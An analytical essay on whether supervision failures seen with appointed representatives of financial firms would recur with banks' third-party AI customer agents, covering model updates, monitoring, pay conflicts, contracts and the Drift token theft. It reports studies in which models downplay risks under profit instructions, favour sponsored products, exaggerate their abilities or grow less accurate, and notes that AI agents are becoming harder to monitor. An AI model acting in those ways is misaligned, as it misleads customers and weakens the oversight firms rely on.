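A bank may test an AI agent thoroughly in June, but if the supplier updates the model in July, the bank will be using an agent it hasn't tested. Representatives also change their practices without telling their principal firms, but a change by one representative affects only that representative's customers, while a model update can affect every customer the agent serves.

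Suppliers can also change the supervision. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, instead of asking the user to approve actions. Users who had already chosen a different default could keep it, and large business customers initially had to opt in. Anthropic announced the change publicly, and its own results suggest that the change made the agent safer, but Anthropic still decided how much human approval there would be by default.

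Other changes are harder to see. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to require approval, an automatic reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user. In one case it allowed Claude to create a draft email. That action was minor, but a bank with this setup could believe that an employee was approving every step when software was approving some of them.

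A bank can repeat its tests after every update only if it knows when updates happen. Its contract could require the supplier to notify it of each one, and the bank could keep testing the agent with a fixed set of questions in case the supplier forgets.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitoring software may also become less effective as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one advanced AI agent now typically monitors another. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

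UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A bank buying a checker would therefore struggle to find out how much the checker misses.

The bank can check what an agent tells a customer against the terms of the product, so the institute's finding matters less there. It matters more when the agent does a long piece of work that the customer doesn't see and the bank needs to know how the agent reached the result. In either case, the bank cannot make the supplier's next model easier to monitor.

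### A prediction

Firms that use third-party AI agents to deal with customers will probably collect far more evidence than principal firms did, but many will not follow it up properly. If a regulator examines a random sample of these firms in depth by the end of 2029, at least a third will be unable to show that they promptly investigate and correct the problems their monitoring finds.

The probability that thin monitoring would recur with AI agents is about 70%. The main reason is that alerts need skilled people, whose number does not grow with the agent's work and whose attention fades. The FCA's 2024 check also supports this estimate, since it found that many yearly reviews were poor. The probability is not higher because the evidence on checking AI comes mostly from programmers, and because banks can search their logs and improve their checkers. For example, if a checker wrongly flagged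 only 1 in 10,000 sound conversations, the imaginary bank would have about 50 alerts a day, nearly all of them real, and one person could follow them up in an afternoon.

The prediction would be wrong if the regulator checked firms' alerts against the original conversations and found that more than two-thirds of firms handled the alerts well. A survey of firms about their own monitoring would not refute it, because most principal firms were also very confident in their monitoring.

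## Whether revenue conflicts would recur with AI agents

A bank with enough skilled reviewers may still ignore what they find if acting on it would cost money. Three such conflicts arose at principal firms: the firm earned money from the representative it supervised, the supervising manager's pay depended on growth, and the representative was too important to challenge. FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a rule for American brokers, covers all three. It requires procedures to keep supervision from being compromised by the supervised person's position, the revenue they generate, or any pay the supervisor derives from them.

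### What a firm gains from light checks

Suppose a representative brings its principal firm £6,000 a year. Light checks cost £1,500 a year and leave a 1% yearly chance of a £200,000 loss. Proper checks cost £8,000 a year and cut that chance to 0.25%. On average, the firm gains £2,500 a year with light checks (£6,000 − £1,500 − £2,000) and loses £2,500 a year with proper ones (£6,000 − £8,000 − £500).

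Proper checks cost £6,500 more than light checks and reduce the chance of a loss by 0.75 percentage points, so they are worth the extra money only if the loss exceeds about £867,000 (£6,500 ÷ 0.0075). Even then, the firm would lose more than £4,000 a year with either kind of check and would do better to drop the representative.

Fines, insurance and the firm's own wealth all change the result:

| Situation | Light checks | Proper checks |
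|---|---|---|
| The firm pays the whole £200,000 | +£2,500 | −£2,500 |
| The firm has only £50,000 to lose | +£4,000 | −£2,125 |
| An insurer pays all but £20,000 | +£4,300 | −£2,050 |
| The loss is £1 million and the firm pays it all | −£5,500 | −£4,500 |
| The loss is £200,000, and light checks also carry a 10% yearly chance of a £60,000 fine | −£3,500 | −£2,500 |

The insurance row omits the premium, which affects the choice only if the insurer charges careful firms less. If the policy excludes the loss, the first row applies, or the second if the firm has little capital. A firm with £50,000 loses the same £50,000 whether its customers lose £200,000 or £2 million.

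If the most anyone could lose is £200,000, proper checks are not worth their cost to anyone, because they cost £6,500 and prevent an average loss of £1,500. The conflict becomes harmful when customers can lose more than the firm will pay. If customers could lose £2 million but the firm had only £200,000, proper checks would prevent an average of £15,000 of losses a year, but the firm would still prefer light checks.

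In the last two rows, penalties make proper checks the better choice, but having no representative is better still. If the possible loss is £867,000, the firm would have to earn about £10,200 a year from the representative to break even on proper checks. Tougher penalties may therefore lead firms to raise their fees or leave the business. Grant Thornton's *Clarity for principal firms on new AR oversight rules* reports that many firms have been reducing their number of representatives in response to closer scrutiny.

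The numbers in this example are invented, and real costs are disputed. In 2021 the FCA estimated that its new rules would cost a firm with five or fewer representatives about £1,000 a year on top of what it already spent on supervision. The Equity Release Council (2022), a trade body, thought the FCA had significantly underestimated the costs and the staff required.

### When the bank pays the supplier

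Hosts depend on fees from the businesses they supervise, whereas a bank normally pays the supplier of its AI agent. Dropping the agent would save the bank that payment, so the fee incentive is reversed. But using the agent also saves the bank money on staff. According to Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing*, an AI agent can resolve a customer's problem for about $0.99 to $1.50, compared with roughly $10 to $15 for a person. Current agents often resolve 60% to 80% of conversations by themselves.

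The imaginary bank's agent holds 50,000 conversations a day. If it resolves 70% of them and saves $10 each time, the bank saves $350,000 a day. Passing another 5,000 conversations a day to staff would cost the bank about $18 million a year. Reviewing the agent's alerts took about six people a day, or ten employees allowing for weekends and holidays. Those ten would cost about £1 million a year at the FCA's 2016 figure of £100,000 for an experienced compliance employee.

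The bank can easily afford to look for problems, unlike the insurance firms that admitted they could not afford to supervise all their representatives. It is more likely to resist an expensive remedy, such as letting more customers speak to a person. Sacra's figures are for customer service in general, and the savings may be smaller if agents mostly resolve the easy cases.

A bank whose AI agent sells insurance or loans earns money from those sales, so it has much the same conflict as a principal firm whose representative sells a policy. This is true whether the bank bought the agent or built it.

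### Suppliers paid by result

Some suppliers charge for each problem their agent resolves, but they define a resolution differently. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Zendesk charges $1.50 if the customer does not make contact again within 72 hours. Salesforce charges $2 for its Help Agent if the customer confirms that the case is resolved. Intercom charges $0.99 for Fin if the customer confirms satisfaction or leaves without asking for a person within 24 hours.

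Suppose an agent priced like Fin wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers private hire. The customer leaves satisfied, the supplier earns its fee and the bank avoids the cost of a call. Nobody has a reason to check the answer until the customer makes a claim.

In *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, criticised a firm that checked sales by asking customers yes-or-no questions and concentrating on whether they were satisfied. Such checks can miss misleading sales, because a customer who has been misled may still be satisfied.

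Other suppliers' charges are closer to a sales commission. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, a vendor's blog post, lists prevented cancellations, upsells and cross-sells among the results Sierra charges for. A supplier paid for preventing cancellations earns more if its agent talks customers out of leaving, including those who should leave. The post also recommends letting buyers check the count of results themselves, and says most arguments about this kind of pricing fail on that point.

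Pricing by result may not spread far. Activant Capital, an investor, cites a Piper Sandler survey in which only 7% of large businesses preferred it. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* notes that it is hard for supplier and buyer to agree on what counts as evidence of a resolution. A bank that pays a flat fee avoids giving its supplier the incentive that pricing by result creates, but the bank still saves money whenever a customer does not reach a person.

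### Marketplaces that share the revenue

Companies that run AI agent marketplaces are in a position more like a host's. Salesforce takes 15% of what suppliers sell through its marketplace, according to Salesforce's *How Is Revenue Shared in AgentExchange Checkout?*. If a supplier sells ten licences at $50 a month each, Salesforce earns $75 a month and would lose that income by removing the product.

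Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also opened its marketplace to other companies' agents (AWS, 2025). It charges a commission of 1.5% to 20%, depending on the product and the deal (Aggarwal, 2026, *AWS Marketplace Fees in 2026*). Cloud companies have another reason to list agents, because agents account for a growing share of the computing they sell, according to an analyst quoted by Channel Dive.

A host accepts legal responsibility for its representatives' business, but a bank that buys an AI agent from a marketplace remains responsible for the agent. The marketplace's commission is therefore mainly a reason for the bank not to rely on the marketplace's checks.

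### Managers whose pay depends on growth

The FSA's 2013 report shows that firms without appointed representatives can also have this conflict. The FSA examined 22 firms that employed their own sales staff and found that 20 had bonus schemes with features that increased the risk of mis-selling. Of those 20, 11 were not managing the risk properly. Some sales managers earned bonuses on the sales of staff whose work they also checked. In the 2016 insurance review, one firm had an outsider both recruit and monitor its representatives, and paid him according to the volume of their business.

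A supervisor's bonus can depend on an AI agent's results. The manager who proposed the agent may have promised that it would save a certain amount, and the same manager may decide whether a run of bad answers is serious enough to suspend it. Little public evidence seems to exist on how many financial firms give managers targets for using AI or for saving money with it, so this part of the comparison is mostly inference.

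Staff may still face pressure to sell even without a bonus. In 2015, after banks had reformed their sales bonuses, the FCA heard from whistleblowers and the press that some banks may have put more pressure on staff in other ways. It thought middle managers were particularly likely to face a conflict between sales results and the way staff sold products. A bank could similarly pay a manager a fixed salary and still judge them mainly on how many calls the AI agent had taken over.

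FINRA's rule is a better remedy. It bars supervisors from reporting to, or having their pay set by, the people they supervise, and a firm too small to comply must document why. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to let someone outside the business line suspend it. Large banks already have separate risk departments that could do this, but a small broker may not.

### Suppliers too powerful to challenge

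Some principal firms could not control representatives much larger than themselves. The FSCP, a panel that advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, pointed out that a representative's regulated income could exceed its principal's. The FCA worried that a small principal firm might come to depend on such a representative and be unable to compensate customers if it failed.

A small broker that buys an agent built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic is in a similar position, and the published terms favour the supplier in several ways. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require the customer to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose and to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how it uses the service. A principal firm, by contrast, needs to get information from the business it supervises. British regulators expect banks to secure audit rights over important outsourced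 services, but a bank may have to negotiate for them.

The terms also limit what a customer can recover. Anthropic's terms generally limit either side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) describes a similar limit, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

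Such a cap weakens the supplier's reason to be careful. Suppose a bank pays £100,000 a year, and more testing by the supplier would cut the yearly chance of a large claim from 1% to 0.25%. The supplier can lose at most £100,000, so avoiding liability to this bank justifies only £750 of extra testing a year, however much the bank's customers might lose. But the same tests can serve many banks. With 1,000 such banks, the supplier would have reason to spend £750,000 a year, and more if a scandal would drive banks away.

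Notice of changes is another weakness. A services agreement that OpenAI published in 2025 requires the company to notify a customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice. An update that made the agent more persuasive, or more willing to guess, would not obviously reduce what it can do, so this clause might not require notice. Five days is very little time for a bank to test the new version and find a replacement.

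A bank that uses OpenAI's services has to monitor the company's *Service terms* as well as its own contract, because the terms override the contract where the two conflict. OpenAI updated the terms on 13 November 2026.

These are standard terms, and a large bank can probably negotiate better ones. Competition also helps customers. Activant Capital reports that Intercom cut Fin's price from $2 to $0.99 per resolution. But a bank that has let its call-centre staff go cannot easily threaten to leave its supplier, even if other suppliers would welcome its business.

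Ownership ties can make it even harder for a firm to challenge a representative or supplier. Aldridge and Corcoran (2025) write in *FCA shining spotlight on oversight of appointed representatives, especially group entities* that some principal firms have assumed that a representative in their own group needs less supervision. A bank that has invested in its AI supplier might make the same mistake.

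### Does software have a commission to chase?

Unlike a car dealer, an AI agent gains nothing from a sale. But it can still favour sales because of its instructions, its training or the way the bank chooses between versions of it.

The best evidence on instructions comes from *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), which tested eight AI models on internal documents from an imaginary manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning, such as a rise in workplace accidents, and an expert's reassurance. In some trials, the models also received instructions to treat maximising profit as their main objective, and to raise serious matters but not routine ones.

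Across 3,600 trials, the profit instruction made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassurance. The share of trials in which they recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models almost always acknowledged the risk, so they had not overlooked it. Even an instruction to use "sound business judgment" had a similar effect in a follow-up test, while an instruction to put safety first had almost none.

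So argues that this difference shows a failure of alignment, because models that merely followed instructions would have responded to both. Alternatively, the models may already have been cautious, so a safety instruction would have changed little.

Two models shifted by more than 15 points, while three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, barely changed. In a small further test, the profit instruction had almost no effect on the most susceptible model when it reasoned for longer. A repeat of the experiment set in investment management found a 10-point shift, but this could have been due to chance. None of the models was selling anything to a customer, so the study applies more directly to software that monitors an agent and decides which problems staff should see.

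*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment on selling by Wu and colleagues. When the company running the assistant gently favoured a sponsored flight, most of 23 leading models recommended it, although it cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* found the same tendency in other models, but a short request from the user almost eliminated it. A bank's customer would have to know to make such a request.

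Training for commercial success can have similar effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to win an audience's approval also produced more harmful behaviour. It cites another in which agents that could rewrite their own instructions learned to exaggerate their abilities and so won more contracts. The paper's own experiment is perhaps more worrying for a bank, because some agents came to use less text and give less accurate answers even though nobody had told them how payment worked or given them feedback.

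A bank could produce the same result by accident. If it tests two versions of an agent and keeps whichever sells more insurance, it may be keeping the one that mentions fewer exclusions. Repeating this test every month would favour mis-selling. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) argues that companies gain from more persuasive AI, while the harm from deception usually falls on the public.

The agent's supplier may have its own interests too. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes advertising in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. The advertising is mostly labelled and kept apart from the answers. These are consumer services, and their advertising does not show that an agent sold to a bank would favour anyone's products.

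Suppliers' systems differ in how they recommend products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of its answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. The study did not test whether payments influenced the recommendations. Before buying a system, a bank would still want to know how often the system expresses such preferences.

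The bank can delete a sales target from an AI agent's instructions and rerun the same test conversations to see what changes. This is one clear advantage over a principal firm, which could not make a car dealer stop wanting the commission.

### Three predictions

These predictions assume that, by the end of 2029, a financial regulator will have examined the decisions, managers' pay and supplier contracts of at least ten firms whose third-party AI agents deal with customers.

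There is about a 70% chance that the regulator will find at least one firm that delayed fixing a known problem, or made it hard for customers to reach a person, partly to protect savings or sales. This is likely because the savings are large and principal firms have admitted to similar motives, but a regulator may struggle to prove why a firm delayed. The prediction would be wrong if the regulator examined how firms had handled known problems and found no such case.

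There is about a 65% chance that, at a quarter or more of the firms, someone with the power to suspend the AI agent will also have a target or bonus tied to the agent's savings, sales or use. The estimate is not higher because large banks often separate these roles, and because the evidence comes from sales managers rather than people who run AI agents. The prediction would be wrong if pay records and job descriptions showed such a conflict at fewer than a quarter of the firms.

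There is about an 80% chance that most of the smaller firms will have contracts that cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and give the firm no right to delay a change to the model, because these firms have little power to alter standard terms. For the largest banks, the chance is only about 35%. The prediction would be wrong for either group if most of that group's contracts had a substantially higher cap or let the firm keep the old version while it tested the new one.

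## Whether poor checks before appointment would recur with AI agents

The insurance firms in the FCA's 2016 review often made only tick-box checks on new representatives, so some may not have known whom they were appointing. Evidence from the United States suggests that better information would not have solved the problem, because firms there regularly hire financial advisers with public records of misconduct.

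### Hiring people with a record

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of advisers' jobs, complaints and penalties. They counted six of its 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including regulatory penalties and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award. They left out complaints that were pending or that the customer had lost.

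About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Between a quarter and a third of them had offended more than once, depending on how offences are counted, compared with about 2% if misconduct were random. Each year, an adviser with a past offence was 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit a new one than colleagues at the same firm in the same county. The average yearly chance was 0.6%, so past offenders were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

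Firms did react to misconduct. In the following year, 48% of offenders left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% for other leavers. Overall, about 21% of offenders moved to another firm and 27% left the industry.

Nearly one in five advisers at Oppenheimer had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Firms that hired more advisers with records were also less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct, a pattern Egan and colleagues call "matching on misconduct".

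A firm can have a commercial reason to hire an offender. The average settlement was about $550,000. If every new offence cost the firm that much, an offender's extra 2.4 percentage points of yearly risk would cost it $13,200 a year. An adviser who brought in more profit than that could be worth hiring, even if the firm had read the whole record. This estimate leaves out fines and damage to the firm's reputation, but it overstates the usual settlement cost, because the median was $40,000.

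Honda (2025), in *Financial Adviser Misconduct and Labor Market Penalties*, repeated part of the analysis with data from 2008 to 2018. Honda criticised the combined measure of misconduct because one of its six categories is leaving a job after an allegation, which almost guarantees a departure. This category raised departures by 75 percentage points, while the other kinds of misconduct raised them by only 10. Firms are therefore more tolerant of customer disputes and regulatory penalties than the 48% figure suggests. Among advisers with a record of misconduct, firms were also more likely to part with those who were non-white than with those who were white.

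American advisers differ from appointed representatives, and many are ordinary employees. Wells Fargo Advisors Financial Network, one of the firms where more than one in seven advisers had a record, uses independent advisers, but one firm is too little evidence to show that independence makes hiring worse.

### An AI agent's record

A bank that wanted to check an AI agent in the same way would look for test results, past incidents and reports by outside security experts. Suppliers publish little of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. For agents sold to businesses, the kind a bank would buy, about two-thirds of the entries were empty.

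Suppliers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. All but five agents had some documented compliance standard, such as ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security. Such a certificate is useful, but it doesn't show a bank whether the agent will describe an insurance policy correctly.

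Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself. For most of the others, a buyer could at best read about the underlying model. The researchers warn that information about the model alone can give false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and the tools it can use. For example, a model that is harmless when it can only write text may cause losses once it can issue refunds.

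For example, HubSpot says an outside company tested Breeze, its agent builder for businesses, for security weaknesses, but gives no method or results. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will use the agents for, and those customers have no way to inspect the model. A bank would have to test such an agent on the bank's own products and with its own instructions.

The index covers only public information, and a bank may get more under a confidentiality agreement. It is also almost a year old and excludes agents built for one industry. But when its researchers asked the companies behind the 30 agents to correct their entries, only four sent substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety.

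Past incidents predict an AI agent's future conduct less well than a person's. Advisers' habits seem to last, since those with an offence nine years earlier were still more likely than average to offend. But a single update can introduce or remove an AI agent's faults. The supplier stays the same from one version to the next, so a bank should look at how quickly the supplier has disclosed and fixed past problems.

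A bank buying AI agents also has less choice than a firm hiring advisers. The United States has more than 600,000 registered advisers, so a firm can easily refuse anyone with a record. But almost all the agents in the index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight agents, including products from all three companies, had known incidents or reported security concerns. If a bank refused every supplier with an incident on its record, it might be left with suppliers whose products nobody had examined closely.

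### Why a check at purchase expires

An AI agent can change in three ways after a bank has approved it. The supplier may replace the model, someone may rewrite the instructions, or the bank may connect the agent to another system. If the model changes four times a year, the instructions change monthly and the bank connects two more systems a year, the agent changes 18 times a year, or about once every three weeks. A bank that checked the agent only once a year would, for most of the year, be relying on a check of an earlier version.

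Giving an agent a new tool can matter more than replacing its model. If an agent wrongly identifies one customer in 10,000, the mistake may be harmless while the agent only quotes savings rates. Once the agent can close accounts, the same mistake could close the wrong person's account. Earlier test results would still be accurate, but they would no longer show how much harm the agent could do.

The supplier's own suppliers change too. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of security notices, lists three companies added in 2026, one each in February, March and at the end of May, to help provide services that include Drift, a chat agent for websites. Salesloft bought Drift in 2024. A company that checked Drift in 2023 and never checked again would now be relying on a different owner and at least three more businesses.

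A bank that knew about such changes could respond with an extra review, as principal firms must when a representative adopts a new business model. Clari/Salesloft announced these three publicly, so the bank would only have needed to assign someone to read the notices.

### The theft through Drift

In August 2025 thieves used Drift's connections to steal data from hundreds of companies. One was Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, and had connected Drift to Salesforce, where it kept customers' details and support requests.

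To make such a connection, a company gives the agent a token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password. Salesloft kept its customers' tokens on Drift's cloud servers. According to Clari/Salesloft, between March and June 2025 an intruder entered the account where Salesloft stored its software code, and then reached Drift's servers and took the tokens. Because the tokens were genuine, the intruder did not have to break into each customer's systems.

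*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder copied large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The intruder also used stolen tokens to open a very small number of Google email accounts that companies had connected to Drift.

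The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and a Google analyst later told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. By comparison, RI Advice's representatives had nine security incidents in six years, each at a particular office.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first entered its Salesforce records on 12 August and spent several days learning how they were organised. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August.

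Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own keys in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. It told the affected customers on 2 September. Cloudflare wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use", and did not try to blame Salesloft.

### What the Drift case is evidence of

Drift's chat agent did not mislead anyone or exceed its instructions, and a bank could have tested its answers for months without finding the problem. Tokens from ordinary software would have been just as useful to the thieves. From late October 2025 they or others did something similar through Gainsight, a program for managing customer relationships, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) suggests that more than 200 organisations' tokens were at risk.

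The case is better evidence about standing access, which stays open when nobody is using it. Drift needed to look up or record details during a conversation, but its token also let whoever held it copy years of Cloudflare's support cases at once. AI agents are more useful when they can reach more systems, so companies will be tempted to give them broad access.

It also shows that many firms can depend on one supplier's security. Like principal firms that share a representative, hundreds of firms that buy the same agent may each assume that someone else has inspected the supplier.

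This does not prove that the victims chose Drift carelessly, because the published accounts do not describe what most of them checked before buying it. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft's fullest account of the intrusion, given in September, still did not explain how the intruder got into the company's code account, so it is hard to know whether a customer's inspection would have found the weakness.

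However, some customers had set conditions that protected them whether or not Salesloft was secure. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, also used Drift. Since late 2023 it had required suppliers of its most important software to support a list of security measures, including limiting tokens to approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the thieves tried to use its token from an unapproved address and were blocked. Okta has a commercial interest in promoting such measures, but its account is specific and gives a simple reason for the failure.

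Sophos (2025), another security company, had installed Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and believed this had significantly reduced the risk to customers' data. Before switching the agent on, each company only had to consider what would happen if somebody stole its access, without needing to predict the attack.

CyberScoop reports that many companies do not restrict tokens in this way because it takes a lot of manual work and needs help from every supplier. Principal firms gave similar reasons for not supervising their representatives. A bank's project team may also see no benefit from restricting a token, since the agent works just as well at launch without the restrictions.

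### Ending an agent's access

A bank that stops using an AI agent has to cancel the agent's access as well as the contract. SpyCloud was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, according to its *Salesloft Drift Incident*, but the theft still exposed data from its Salesforce records. SpyCloud revoked the access token only after learning of the incident. Sophos's Secureworks business, by contrast, had shut down its Drift account and all its connections in April 2025.

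Even the supplier may be unable to close every connection. Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other systems with keys they managed themselves, and they had to cancel each key in the system it connected to. A bank without a list of its agent's connections might miss one.

Stopping an agent can also be difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that four of its 30 agents could act by themselves but had no documented way for a user to stop them. Some business platforms only offered the option to stop every agent or withdraw the whole system. A bank on such a platform might hesitate to stop a faulty insurance agent, because it would also have to switch off the agent that reports stolen cards.

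Salesloft took its chat agent, Drift, offline from 5 to 16 September 2025, which removed it from customers' websites. Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators found no evidence that the thieves had stolen data through it. Users of that product could keep working, but their records stopped updating, and Salesloft later had to help them reconcile the two sets of data. A bank can therefore lose an agent because of another supplier's decision.

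An AI supplier may hold the only full record of the agent's conversations, just as some representatives held the customer records. Clari/Salesloft deletes customers' data on request. This helps protect privacy, but a bank that requested deletion too early could destroy the evidence it needed to settle complaints. The bank should copy the conversations before requesting deletion or, better still, store them itself from the start. Audit rights would not help much if the supplier had already deleted the records.

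### Four remedies

A bank could give an agent access in stages, first letting it answer general questions, then letting it read the records of the customer it is talking to, and only later letting it change anything. An agent cannot simply ignore a limit that the bank has built into its access, the way John Doyle could ignore RI Advice's rule that his advice needed approval.

Limits also reduce what a thief can take. The imaginary bank's agent has 50,000 conversations a day, or about 35 a minute. If its token could open only 35 customer records a minute, a three-minute theft would expose about 100 customers. But the limit would mainly slow a thief down. One who went unnoticed for five days could still open 250,000 records, so the bank would also need an alarm for unusual use.

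Requiring approval after every change would directly address the problem of checks going out of date, but 18 full reviews a year would soon become a formality. A bank could instead rerun its tests automatically after every change, and require a person's approval only when the agent gets a new tool, new data or a new company behind it. The bank could still miss a change to the model if the supplier doesn't announce it.

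**A public register of agents.** BrokerCheck made it possible to identify repeat offenders, and a register of AI incidents could do the same for suppliers. But firms hired advisers whose records anyone could read, so publication alone would not make banks careful. A register can also be incomplete. Brokers can sometimes have entries removed, a practice that *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examines. Similarly, an AI supplier could separate a troubled product from its record by renaming it.

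A register entry for an agent would also be hard to interpret, because two banks could give the same product different instructions and tools. A register of suppliers and their incidents would be more useful than a list of approved agents, which customers might mistake for a guarantee.

**Authorising suppliers.** If 700 firms each spent two days checking the same supplier, they would use 1,400 working days and mostly ask the same questions. A regulator could spend 100 days on one inspection, look much more deeply, and demand documents that a small broker would never get.

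Authorisation has limits, though, since 7% of the registered advisers studied by Egan and colleagues had misconduct records. Stricter rules can also move the problem elsewhere. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that FINRA's proposals against high-risk brokers drove thousands out of its system. Most stayed in financial services, many selling insurance under state regulators, and former offenders continued to have higher levels of misconduct there. Similarly, a supplier that failed a financial regulator's inspection could keep selling to companies in other industries.

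A regulator also cannot decide how much access each bank should give its agent. Staged access is the best place to start, because a bank can introduce it without waiting for the supplier or new laws, and similar restrictions worked for Okta. Authorisation would add the most where firms are too small to inspect a supplier themselves.

### Two predictions

Suppose that by the end of 2029 a financial regulator has examined the purchase records of at least 20 randomly chosen firms that use third-party AI agents to deal with customers.

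There is about a 75% chance that at least half of these firms will be missing a test of the agent itself by someone other than the supplier, a new check after the latest major change, or both. Suppliers publish little about their agents, the agents change often, and in 2024 principal firms often did their yearly reviews badly even though the rules required them. The estimate is not higher because a bank can test an agent before buying it, which is much easier than testing a car dealer.

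Firms are less likely to repeat the American practice of knowingly hiring offenders. There is about a 40% chance that at least a quarter of the firms will have bought an agent despite knowing of a serious problem that the supplier had not fixed. Such problems are hard to avoid because there are few model makers, but many buyers will not know about them because there is no public register like BrokerCheck for suppliers. The prediction would be wrong if the regulator compared the firms' records with the suppliers' known incidents and found that fewer than a quarter of the firms had made such a purchase.
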